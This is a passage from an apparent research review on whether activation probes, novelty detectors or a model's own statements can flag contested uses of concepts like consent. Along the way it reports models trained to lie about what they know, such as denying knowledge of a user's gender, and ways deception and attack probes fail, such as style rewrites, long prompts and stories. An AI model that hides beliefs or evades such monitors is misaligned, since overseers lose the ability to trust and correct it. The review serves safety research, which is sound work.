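| Signed form for a flu jab | Familiar | Settled | Low | Low |
| Unread terms | Familiar | Contested | High | Low |
| Kelp barge log | Unfamiliar | Settled | Low | High |
| Late mother's chatbot | Unfamiliar | Contested | High | High |

Both hypotheses predict the same result for the flu jab and the chatbot, so a test that uses only prompts like those can't distinguish between them, however large it is. The useful evidence comes from the barge log and the unread terms, where the predictions differ.

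A real signal may respond to both disputes and unfamiliar text. Suppose the average scores, in the order of the table, are 10, 13, 30 and 33. A dispute adds 3 to the score and unfamiliar text adds 20, so the signal contains some information about disputes, but a dispute never moves the average past an alarm threshold of 20. If the averages were 10, 10, 30 and 45, the signal would respond to disputes only in unfamiliar text, and it would still fail to detect the unread terms.

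### How an unfamiliarity detector can look good

Imagine a test with 200 contested prompts and 200 settled ones, divided as follows.

| | Contested | Settled |
|---|---|---|
| **Unfamiliar text** | 160 | 40 |
| **Familiar text** | 40 | 160 |

A detector that flags every unfamiliar prompt and nothing else catches 160 of the 200 contested prompts (80 per cent) and wrongly flags 40 of the 200 settled ones (20 per cent). Its AUROC is the probability that it ranks a random contested prompt above a random settled one, with ties counted as half. It ranks the contested prompt higher when that prompt is unfamiliar and the settled one is familiar, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The two tie when both are unfamiliar (0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16) or both are familiar (0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16). The AUROC is therefore 0.64 + 0.32/2 = 0.80.

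The detector would get that respectable result without measuring anything about values. It flags every unfamiliar prompt and no familiar ones, whether or not they are contested, so its AUROC within each group is 0.5. If we swapped the two columns, so that most of the settled prompts were unfamiliar, its overall AUROC would be 0.2.

### An experiment that would separate the hypotheses

A better test would have equal numbers of prompts in all four groups and report the AUROC separately for familiar and unfamiliar text. With 100 prompts in each group, a detector that guesses at random would usually score between 0.42 and 0.58 on each kind of text, so the test could detect a moderately good signal but not a very weak one.

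Researchers could label the prompts by how much people still disagree once they know the relevant facts. They would need a separate measure of familiarity, such as how well the model predicts the text or how often the topic appears in a public collection of web pages. Using the novelty score itself to measure familiarity would make the test circular.

Rewriting the prompts in two ways would be a stronger check. The first changes the wording but keeps the dispute, for example by translating the question about unread terms into Swahili or writing it as a ship's log. A signal that tracks disputes should stay about the same. Xu and colleagues trained probes for ethical frameworks that did poorly on a milder version of this check, because the probes' predictions changed when the scenarios were only reworded. The second changes the dispute but keeps nearly all the wording. If the man clicks "I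 agree" on terms he *has* read, few people would deny that he consented, so the signal should fall.

The groups also need to match in length and difficulty. Differences in length alone were enough to produce some of the high scores that Saghir re-examined. To match difficulty, some settled prompts should be hard to follow: "Ana let Ben sign for her until Friday. On Thursday she told him she had changed her mind, and he signed that evening. Did she consent?" The answer is no, but a reader has to keep track of the days. A signal that is high on this prompt may be responding to the effort of following it.

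Finally, the researchers should compare each signal with methods that don't use activations, such as the entropy of the model's repeated verdicts and a simple classifier that uses only the words of the prompt. The classifier would help address the objection that Staliūnaitė and colleagues raised about ambiguous questions, where added names and dates could reveal the answer. The researchers should also choose the layer and threshold using some values, such as fairness and harm, and test them on another, such as consent.

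No published study appears to have run this whole design on a language model's activations, but much of the material for it exists.

### Where the labels could come from

The closest match for a single value is *PluriHarms* (2026), a benchmark about harm with 150 prompts and 15,000 ratings from 100 people. It places each prompt on two scales, one from harmless to harmful and one from agreement to disagreement. The second scale is needed because a middling average rating could mean that everyone finds a request slightly harmful, or that the request is contested, with half the raters finding it harmless and half finding it very harmful. The benchmark is small for our purpose, though. Dividing the prompts evenly would leave about 37 per group, and a useless detector could then score anywhere from about 0.37 to 0.63 on each half by chance.

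*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) provides a much larger set of 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgements. The dilemmas come from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. For each dilemma, the researchers record the share of commenters who took the majority view, from 0.5 for an even split to 1 for complete agreement. To reduce the chance that a model had memorised the posts, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them without the forum's jargon and kept only the 7.2 per cent that it never recognised as coming from the forum. The originals and the rewrites could serve as more and less familiar versions of the same dispute.

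*Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) describes another set from the same forum, with 135 dilemmas chosen to cover different levels of disagreement. However, Reddit commenters choose which posts to answer, and they may disagree because they imagine different facts. They also judge who was to blame overall, which isn't the same as judging whether someone consented.

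Researchers who need separate groups of contested and uncontested cases have to set a cut-off. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) counts a moral story as lacking consensus if at most 70 per cent of people gave the most common answer, which left 43 stories from a dataset with 25 answers per story. A sample of 25 is rather small for this, because even if 80 per cent of the population would give the same answer, about one sample in nine would fall below the cut-off by chance. Leaving out the cases near the boundary would be safer.

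MoralChoice, a dataset from 2023, has 687 scenarios with a clearly better action, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run driver, and 680 dilemmas, such as whether to respect a relative's wish for assisted suicide. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) points out that the MoralChoice dilemmas were new, whereas models have probably read a great deal about trolley problems. The MoralChoice dilemmas could therefore supply contested cases in unfamiliar text, and trolley problems could supply them in familiar text, although assisted suicide is widely discussed and models trained since 2023 may have seen the dataset. Most of these dilemmas also set one clear rule against another, so we would still need to write cases in which the meaning of a single value is in doubt.

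### Harmless conversations in Swahili

Feng and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about settled cases in unfamiliar text. They tested guard models, with and without novelty measures, on 500 harmless conversations translated into Swahili. They set every threshold so that the monitor flagged 1 per cent of ordinary safe conversations.

| Monitor | Unsafe conversations caught | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
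|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| Guard model and perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| Guard model and Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| The same, with 20 Swahili examples in the reference set | 44.8% | 7.6% |

Adding Mahalanobis distance made the monitor flag nearly all the harmless conversations that had been translated. Translation does not make a harmless conversation harmful, so this result is what we would expect if the distance responds to unfamiliar text rather than contested values.

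Adding 20 Swahili examples to the reference set removed most of the false alarms without reducing the share of unsafe conversations caught. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can easily deal with harmless oddities once they have checked them. But distance from the reference set still doesn't measure harm. With the added examples, Swahili counts as normal, so the detector would presumably also be less likely to flag a harmful conversation in Swahili. Feng and colleagues didn't test this, and their study had no group of cases on which people disagreed.

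### Small changes of wording that change the moral question

We can also compare texts that are almost equally familiar but differ morally. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) made small changes to moral scenarios that models had previously judged much as people do. For example, people think it far less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, but the models rated the two campaigns about equally. The paper concludes that models generalise by similarity of wording rather than of meaning. If so, any signal computed from their answers would be less reliable.

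Liga and colleagues got a more encouraging result with a classifier trained on activations to separate moral judgements from other kinds, such as judgements of taste. They applied it without retraining to closely matched pairs of phrases. In about 90 per cent of the pairs, it gave the higher moral score to the phrase that people had classed as moral, and leaving the word "morally" out of the prompt made almost no difference. The activations therefore contained information about the kind of judgement beyond what familiar cue words can explain. But the pairs differ in whether a question is moral, so the result doesn't show whether activations also reflect disagreement about the answer.

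### Agents that learned the wrong goal

The closest thing to a test on familiar but unsettled cases comes from CoinRun, the platform game described in the first section. "Get the coin" and "reach the right-hand wall" fit the training levels equally well. When the coin moves to the middle of the level, the two goals call for different behavior, but everything on the screen is still familiar.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether an agent could recognise this situation and ask for help. They trained one agent on levels with the coin at the end, and an expert on levels with the coin in random places. They put the first agent in the expert's levels and let the expert choose the agent's move whenever a measure of uncertainty passed a threshold. They varied the thresholds over 1,000 levels to compare the measures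 at equal rates of asking for help.

Five of the measures used the agent's probabilities for its next move, such as the highest probability or the entropy. All five improved on never asking, but asking at random moments worked much better. The agent rarely asked when it met the coin, and mostly asked after passing the coin and reaching the wall.

The researchers then tried a novelty detector on the agent's activations at the second-to-last layer. It did about as well as making requests at random, and they found no connection between its requests and whether a coin was visible in the middle of the level.

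To find out why, they trained two further systems on the test levels to decide when to ask. Both did far better than the earlier methods. The one given the screen asked on 11.4 per cent of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The one given only the agent's activations asked on 6.1 per cent of steps with the coin visible and 13.4 per cent without it. It had learned to ask near ledges, where the test levels often had coins. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's activations did not represent the coin at all, since the agent had never needed it to earn a reward. If so, no detector could have used those activations to tell whether the coin was visible.

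Plaut's research agenda, *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, reports a follow-up by Czempin and colleagues in which the expert, once asked, takes over for the rest of the level. The more sophisticated detectors, including the novelty detectors and a method based on disagreement among several models, did no better than deciding at random at the start of each level whether to ask. The two best methods were simple. In one, the agent asked when its highest move probability was low. In the other, it asked with a fixed small probability *q* at every step, the rule used as the random baseline in the first study.

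The second rule works because the chance of having asked grows with time, reaching 1 − (1 − *q*)^*t* after *t* steps. With *q* = 0.01, this is 39 per cent after 50 steps and 87 per cent after 200, so an agent stuck at the wall will probably get help. Plaut notes that this is useful only because reaching the wall does no harm. A model that has already sold a man's data can't repair the mistake by asking afterwards.

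Plaut suggests the novelty detectors failed because moving a small object is a subtler change than researchers usually test. The case of the unread terms is similar, because the text is ordinary and the difficulty is deciding which of two familiar readings applies. Language models have learned from much more varied material than a game-playing agent, so they are more likely to represent both readings. But a detector built on a narrowly trained model may have the same problem as the agent. Feng and colleagues observe that a model's activations can lose distinctions that did not matter in its training set, and they think this explains why their guard model did not distinguish several kinds of misbehaviour from ordinary behaviour.

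### Instability is not the same as ambiguity

Irrelevant text can change a model's moral verdict, so it is risky to treat a changeable verdict as a sign that a case is morally ambiguous, as researchers sometimes do. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, researchers took short passages with no bearing on the moral question, such as descriptions of a pleasant picnic, a morning routine or a foul smell, and placed them before scenarios from MoralChoice and two other collections. In some cases, these distractors shifted a model's moral judgements by 30 per cent or more.

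One of the largest shifts was on settled cases. In Llama 3.2 3B, unpleasant distractor passages lowered the average probability of choosing the clearly better action by about 30 percentage points. A bad smell earlier in the day wouldn't make a person less sure that we should help the victim of a hit-and-run. Much of the effect wasn't due to unpleasantness. In every model, unpleasant passages lowered the probability by at most 9 points more than neutral ones did, so a neutral passage alone must have lowered Llama's by at least 20 points.

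If a distractor lowers the probability of helping from 0.95 to 0.65, the entropy of the verdict rises from 0.20 to 0.65, close to the maximum of 0.69 for an even split. A safeguard based on sampled answers could easily classify such a case as contested, although people agree about it. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably reduce the effect. Most of the models tested were small, and the effects were smaller in GPT-4.1, so this instability may be less of a problem in larger models.

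Verdicts can also change because the model is given a new role. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, had ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, argue for or against a value, for example as a security official or a civil-rights activist discussing surveillance. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the answers expressed the value most strongly when the role favoured it, least strongly when the role opposed it, and somewhere in between with a neutral prompt. The models were following instructions, so the change is weak evidence about whether the case is contested.

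However, instability and ambiguity are somewhat connected. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, four models judged 2,939 posts from the same Reddit forum and many rewritten versions of them. Minor edits, such as changing the weather, flipped 7.5 per cent of verdicts, about as many as asking again about the same text. Retelling the story from a different point of view flipped 24.3 per cent. When a model had first decided that nobody was at fault, its verdict flipped 54 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent when it had blamed the other person.

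One of the fragile cases involved a man who questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models said that nobody was at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. This looks like a close case, where a small change in wording could shift the verdict either way. But the study sorted cases by the models' own first verdicts, so its results don't establish whether the fragile cases were the ones that divide people. Moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system message, where developers put standing instructions, also changed 22.5 per cent of verdicts on the original posts, even though the stories stayed the same.

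A contested case can also produce very stable answers. When Russo and colleagues asked models for repeated verdicts on dilemmas that split people almost evenly, the models often kept choosing the same side, usually "acceptable". On these dilemmas, the GPT models' share of "acceptable" verdicts differed from the human share by an average of 34 percentage points. If people split 50 to 50, a difference that large would mean the model's answers split 84 to 16. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) similarly found that when deciding which patient should receive an organ, people often said they were undecided, but models seldom did.

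Instability is therefore an unreliable sign of a contested value, since a verdict can change when no value is in dispute and stay the same when one is. Running a prompt several times with each of several irrelevant openings would at least show which changes come from the opening. If the verdict differs between openings but stays the same whenever an opening is reused, the context is a more likely cause than a dispute about the value.

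### Why an unfamiliarity detector may still help

The best argument for the existing signals is that new situations probably contain more contested cases. When a technology separates things that used to occur together, as chatbots of the dead separate a person's voice from the person, it creates both unfamiliar text and a new dispute. A detector that responds only to unfamiliar text can therefore help find disputes without representing them.

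Suppose that 100 of 10,000 prompts are contested, and that 80 per cent of the contested prompts and 20 per cent of the settled ones are unfamiliar, as in the earlier example. Flagging all the unfamiliar prompts catches 80 contested cases and 1,980 settled ones. Only about 4 per cent of the flagged prompts are contested, which means too many false alarms for a system that stops and asks a person each time. But flagging the same number at random would catch only about 21 contested cases, so flagging unfamiliar prompts could be good enough for deciding which ones get a slower, more expensive check.

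There is also a theoretical case for asking for help in unfamiliar situations. Plaut describes a proof about an agent that can ask a mentor what to do and otherwise acts on what it has learned. As the number of steps grows, the average reward it loses per step compared with the mentor approaches zero, and so does the fraction of steps on which it asks, even if some mistakes can't be repaired.

The proof assumes that the agent can measure exactly how similar two situations are, and that what it learned in one situation is a good guide to similar ones. Plaut illustrates the second assumption with spots on an X-ray. Spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres usually carry about the same risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, a measure of similarity based on size alone would mislead the agent. Consent could pose the same problem, since "terms he has read" and "terms he has not read" are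 close in wording but may require different answers. Plaut lists as an open question whether standard novelty detectors compute a suitable kind of similarity.

Having a single mentor also makes the agent's problem easier than a language model's. If the mentor has already ruled on unread terms, the agent can safely treat the next such case as familiar. A language model has learned from thousands of people who disagree about unread terms, so a case can be familiar to it and still have no agreed answer.

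The link between novelty and dispute will also weaken as topics such as digital replicas become familiar to newer models. Developers could accidentally speed this up if they respond to repeated alarms by adding twenty conversations about replicas to the reference set, as Feng and colleagues did with Swahili. The alarms may then stop while the dispute continues. Developers would need to check whether people agree about those conversations before treating them as normal.

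## As models grow more capable, is it better to read activations or to ask the model?

Most of the experiments described so far used models that were small or old by the standards of late 2026. Newer models have learned from more text, may represent it in finer detail, and can discuss their own answers more fluently. Instead of reading activations, one could therefore ask the model whether a concept such as consent clearly applies.

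### What greater scale might change

Some signs of novelty should fade as models learn from more text. A model trained on most of what people have published will predict an article about chatbots of the dead fairly well, even if no one has settled who may consent on behalf of the dead. The distance between the model's activations and a reference set doesn't have to shrink too, because a researcher chooses the set. But a more capable model might represent the chatbot of the dead mother as similar to something familiar, such as a relative with power of attorney. The distance would then be small because the model had already stretched the concept.

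The limited evidence on distance scores shows no clear trend as models grow more capable. Chen and colleagues found that Mahalanobis distance detected harmful prompts about as well with Gemma 4 26B as with Llama 3 8B, and less well with GPT-oss-20B, but these models differ in much more than size.

A larger model may instead represent disputes more clearly. Predicting the next word of an argument about unread terms is easier if the model represents both sides, and larger models are better at prediction. Tomov and colleagues' results fit this idea, since variation in the answers of larger Gemma 3 models seemed to reflect ambiguous questions more and missing knowledge less. Post-training can make answers more uniform, so a dispute might remain in the activations after it disappears from sampled answers.

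### Probes for lying at different scales

Researchers have studied the effect of scale mostly with probes for lying. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, found that linear probes for deception did no better than chance in models with 1.5 billion parameters. The probes were 70 to 80 per cent accurate in models above 7 billion and over 90 per cent accurate in the reasoning versions.

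In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They chose trivia questions that each model could answer correctly, then added a prompt that led it either to lie or to be honest. They compared four detectors: two activation probes, a classifier based on output probabilities, and a second model that read the first one's reasoning and answer. All four did better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 between model capability and detector accuracy.

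In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tested probes on models from a single family, Gemma 3, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on clean data at every model size, but did much worse when Kumar changed the style of the text in eight ways. Probes on the larger models seemed to do worse than those on the smaller ones. A Paper Notes summary of the paper gives average AUROCs of 0.76 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.49, about chance, for the largest.

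When Kumar added varied styles to the training data, the probes reached about 0.98 on styles they had not seen, at both model sizes. The larger model's activations contained the distinction, but the probe had missed it because its training data was too narrow. Taken alone, the earlier result could suggest that deception is harder to read in larger models. A developer who moves a consent probe to a newer model could make the same mistake and conclude that the model represents consent poorly, when the problem is the probe's training examples.

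Lies that come from training are much harder to detect than lies that come from a prompt. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something. One version assumed that every user was female and used feminine forms when translating into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. An ordinary deception probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on trained ones, where chance is 0.5. A stretched concept resembles these trained lies in that the answer comes from the model's training and no instruction in the prompt reveals it.

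Larger models do not make every concept easier to probe. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) trained probes to predict how strong the evidence for a medical claim was. In the Qwen3 family, the AUROC fell from 0.757 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.704 at 14 billion, then rose to 0.725 at 32 billion. Probes did worst on models trained to reason. Evidence strength may be a closer comparison for our purpose than lying, because it depends on the world outside the model, as the existence of a dispute does, while a lie depends on what the model is doing.

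The models in the value experiments are also far behind current ones. Several of them used Llama 3.3 70B, which dates from 2024. Cooney and colleagues note that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranks it below a recent Qwen reasoning model with only 2 billion parameters. The experiments that probed for ethical frameworks used models with at most 72 billion parameters, and the strongest current models are commercial ones whose activations outsiders cannot record. We therefore have some evidence about how scale affects the detection of lies, but hardly any for disputed values.

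### Asking the model how sure it is

Anyone who can use a model can ask it a question, without the labelled examples or choice of layer that a probe requires. The answer can also explain the problem, whereas a probe gives only a probability, such as 0.6. For example, the answer might be that courts usually treat a click as consent but that many people object when nobody has read the terms.

However, a model's stated confidence often disagrees with other measures of its confidence. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 30 open models answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. On eight multiple-choice tasks, they compared each rating with the probability the model assigned to its chosen option. The correlation across individual questions averaged only 0.135, a level at which one measure accounts for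 about 2 per cent of the variation in the other.

When the researchers averaged both measures over each task, the averages had a correlation of 0.48. A model may give higher ratings on an easy task than on a hard one, while its ratings within each task are a poor guide to which answers are doubtful. The lower correlation for single cases is the relevant one for a safeguard, which has to decide case by case.

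The correlation is low partly because models often use only the top of the scale. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report close to maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time when simply asked for a percentage. Their stated confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones, while probes on the same questions have AUROCs between 0.6 and 0.8.

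The form of the question may matter. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared several measures of confidence in seven languages. Output probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among repeated answers and then by confidence expressed in words, such as "probably". Confidence stated as a number was the worst. The paper also found that training models to follow instructions improved the calibration of stated confidence, but Zhang and colleagues found that models with this training were worse calibrated than those without it. The effect seems to depend on the models and tasks, so developers would have to test their own model.

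The "internal" signals that Zhang and colleagues used were output probabilities for multiple-choice questions and semantic entropy for longer answers, so their result does not show that activations are more reliable than a model's statements. Agreement between two signals can also mislead. In one of their tasks, models had to pick the humorous edit of a name, and their stated confidence matched their output probabilities unusually well, although they often chose wrongly. The researchers suggest that both signals may have depended on how familiar the names looked.

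Activations are not always more informative. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), activations recorded just before an answer explained 39 per cent of the variation in a model's stated confidence and 58 per cent of the variation in a separate, calibrated measure. But they predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 for the calibrated measure alone.

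### Reading and stating the strength of evidence

Tayebi Arasteh found a wider gap between activations and statements. The study tested 22 open models on 20,611 medical claims, each with one of four grades of evidence from high to very low. In the median model, a linear probe identified the correct grade for 47 per cent of claims. When asked for the grade, the median model was right 22 per cent of the time, slightly worse than random guessing. The stated grades had almost no correlation with the true ones.

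The 47 per cent is slightly worse than always answering "low", which would be right 49 per cent of the time because 1,501 of the 3,093 claims in the test set had that grade. The probes' median AUROC of 0.72 is better evidence that the activations contain information about the grade. But Tayebi Arasteh also found that most of this signal came from the claims' wording, and that it did not carry over to other medical topics or grading systems.

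The probe also had an advantage in this comparison because it learned from more than 14,000 graded claims, while the models saw at most eight examples. About 96 per cent of the graded claims came from one database of clinical trials, where the grade depended on how a trial's risk-of-bias score ranked against those of other trials. Even a doctor could hardly work out that rank from one sentence about the trial's result. The probe could learn which kinds of wording went with which grades, but the models had to guess how the scale worked.

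A test on consent could have the same flaw. If a panel labels cases as contested when fewer than 70 per cent of its members agree, a trained probe can learn that cut-off, but a model that is only asked whether a case is contested has to guess it. To compare them fairly, we should tell the model the cut-off and use the same labelled cases to correct its stated answers for any consistent bias.

Researchers can also combine the two approaches. Cooney and colleagues asked each model whether it had lied in its last message and trained a probe on the activations at its "yes" or "no". On the trained lies, this probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.65, compared with 0.52 for the ordinary probe and 0.50 for the classifier based on output probabilities. A similar probe could read a model's activations as it answers "Does 'consent' clearly apply here?" The question might direct the model's processing to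 the concept and away from the setting.

The model that read the reasoning did best on the trained lies, at 0.82, partly because the researchers had removed any response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden beliefs. A model that stretches a concept without noticing may show no sign of it in its reasoning.

### Can models report changes in their own activations?

Some recent experiments suggest that a model's statements can depend on what is happening in its activations, which would make them more useful. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of sentences to eight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. They disturbed the activations for one sentence in each pair, by setting random entries to zero or adding random noise, and asked the model which sentence they had disturbed.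 With a strong enough disturbance, every model was right about 80 per cent of the time or more, and most were always right.

The researchers asked easy questions, such as which sentence was about animals, to check whether the disturbance made the models favour the disturbed sentence whatever the question. Over a wide range of disturbance strengths, the models still answered correctly, even when the answer was the undisturbed sentence. For most models, they also ruled out the explanation that the disturbed sentence was just less probable.

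Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, looked for the parts of a model that produce such reports. They showed three models ten labelled tokens and either added a concept's direction to the activations at one token or changed nothing. The models had to name the altered position or answer "none". On average, they located the change 44 to 66 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing among the positions. When nothing had changed, they answered "none" 63 to 89 per cent of the time on average, but in one version of the task Llama 3.1 8B did so only 13 per cent of the time.

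Two small groups of attention heads largely determined the model's answers. A set of 32 "gate" heads in the middle layers, about 3 to 4 per cent of all heads, influenced whether the model reported a change at all. One or two "router" heads in a later layer helped select which position it named. The researchers tested this by combining the gate heads' outputs from a run with a change at one position and the router heads' outputs from a run with a change at another. The model usually named the position from the router heads' run. When the gate heads' outputs came from a run with no change, the model named a position much less often.

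These results do not yet show that a model can report that it is stretching a concept. In both experiments, the researchers altered the activations from outside so that they no longer matched the text. But when a model treats a click on unread terms as consent, its activations are the ones its training normally produces for that text, so there may be no disturbance to detect.

Some critics argue that models' reports of added concepts come from a general ability to detect anomalies. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting a change inside the model can still count as introspection. Even if it does, relying on a general anomaly detector would be a problem for identifying stretched concepts, because it would probably respond to the kelp barge log and miss the unread terms.

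A closer test would keep the text about the terms the same and shift the model's activations along a direction that separates "he agreed" from "he understood". We would then ask the model whether consent clearly applies. If this shift changed its answer and equally large shifts in unrelated directions did not, the answer would probably depend on the distinction between agreeing and understanding.

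Models may also be unable to put most of their representations into words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic researchers describe a method called the Jacobian lens. For each token in the vocabulary, it estimates how much a set of activations would raise the chance of the model producing that token now or later, averaged over many texts. The highest-scoring tokens give a rough list of the concepts the model is ready to express. The researchers found that the representations of these concepts also support complex reasoning but form only a small part of what the model represents.

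The lens sometimes reveals reactions that do not appear in the output. When the researchers began a model's reply with words that went against its usual preferences, the token "BUT" appeared in the readout. The conflict was between the model's trained behaviour and the researchers' words, although the signal resembles one of conflict between values. We do not know whether "BUT" would also appear when a model freely applies one reading of a disputed concept. The lens finds only concepts that match single tokens, so it could miss "next of kin".

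A model can learn from articles that people disagree about unread terms, so it can report the dispute without observing its own activations. Asking therefore seems promising for familiar disputes, even if models turn out to be poor at introspection, but less promising for disputes nobody has written about. A model that would describe a dispute correctly when asked may also apply one reading without comment while doing another task, so a safeguard based on asking would have to include the question every time.

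### What Google learned from probes in Gemini

Asking a language model every time is expensive, which is one reason Google uses probes in its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyber-attacks. A probe reuses activations the model has already computed, so it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model check each prompt.

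The researchers tested the probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of them on short prompts and then tried prompts of up to a million tokens, in which an attack request might sit among large amounts of harmless code.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
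| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Probe using short windows of text | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The linear probe fails because it averages scores across tokens. Suppose each token of a 100-token attack scores 4 and each token of code scores −0.1. The average is 1.95 with 100 tokens of code but about −0.1 with 900,000, because the attack is then too small a share of the tokens to affect it much.

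Training on long prompts solved the problem but cost 22 times as much. Kramár and colleagues preferred to average scores over windows of ten tokens and take the highest average. Relying on the highest-scoring tokens can also cause false alarms, because a longer text has more chances to score high by accident. One probe that relied on them caught every long attack but flagged 44 per cent of the long harmless prompts.

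Models that reason at length before answering pose the same problem. A model might weigh two readings of "consent" for 30 tokens, choose one, and then write thousands more as if the matter were settled. Averaging the signal over all the tokens would hide those 30, while taking the maximum would also pick up every brief hesitation about something else.

Asking a language model was more robust to some changes than using a probe. When another model rewrote the attacks as stories, the probe that used short windows missed 42 per cent of them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21 per cent. Combining the two appeared to produce fewer errors than either method alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. The probe classified the clear cases, and Flash checked the roughly 8 per cent with scores in between.

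This is a working version of the proposal to treat a probe's low confidence as a warning sign, and a similar system could check for stretched concepts. A probe would send doubtful cases to a larger model, which would assess whether people disagree about them. But the system would still miss the case of the unread terms if the probe classified a click as consent with high confidence. To catch such cases, developers would have to train the probe on examples that people have labelled as contested, or send some of the high-confidence cases for checking too.

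Models' control over their own activations is a smaller concern for now. In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) found that only three of ten open models could shift a measurement of their activations on a fixed sentence, and by at most about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

Developers also have to decide which errors matter most. When Kramár and colleagues set the threshold for an alarm, they weighted false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because attacks are rare and users would not tolerate constant interruptions. That weighting may suit a chatbot that answers questions about consent, but it would be harder to defend for a system that sells people's data, where a missed case could cause irreversible harm.
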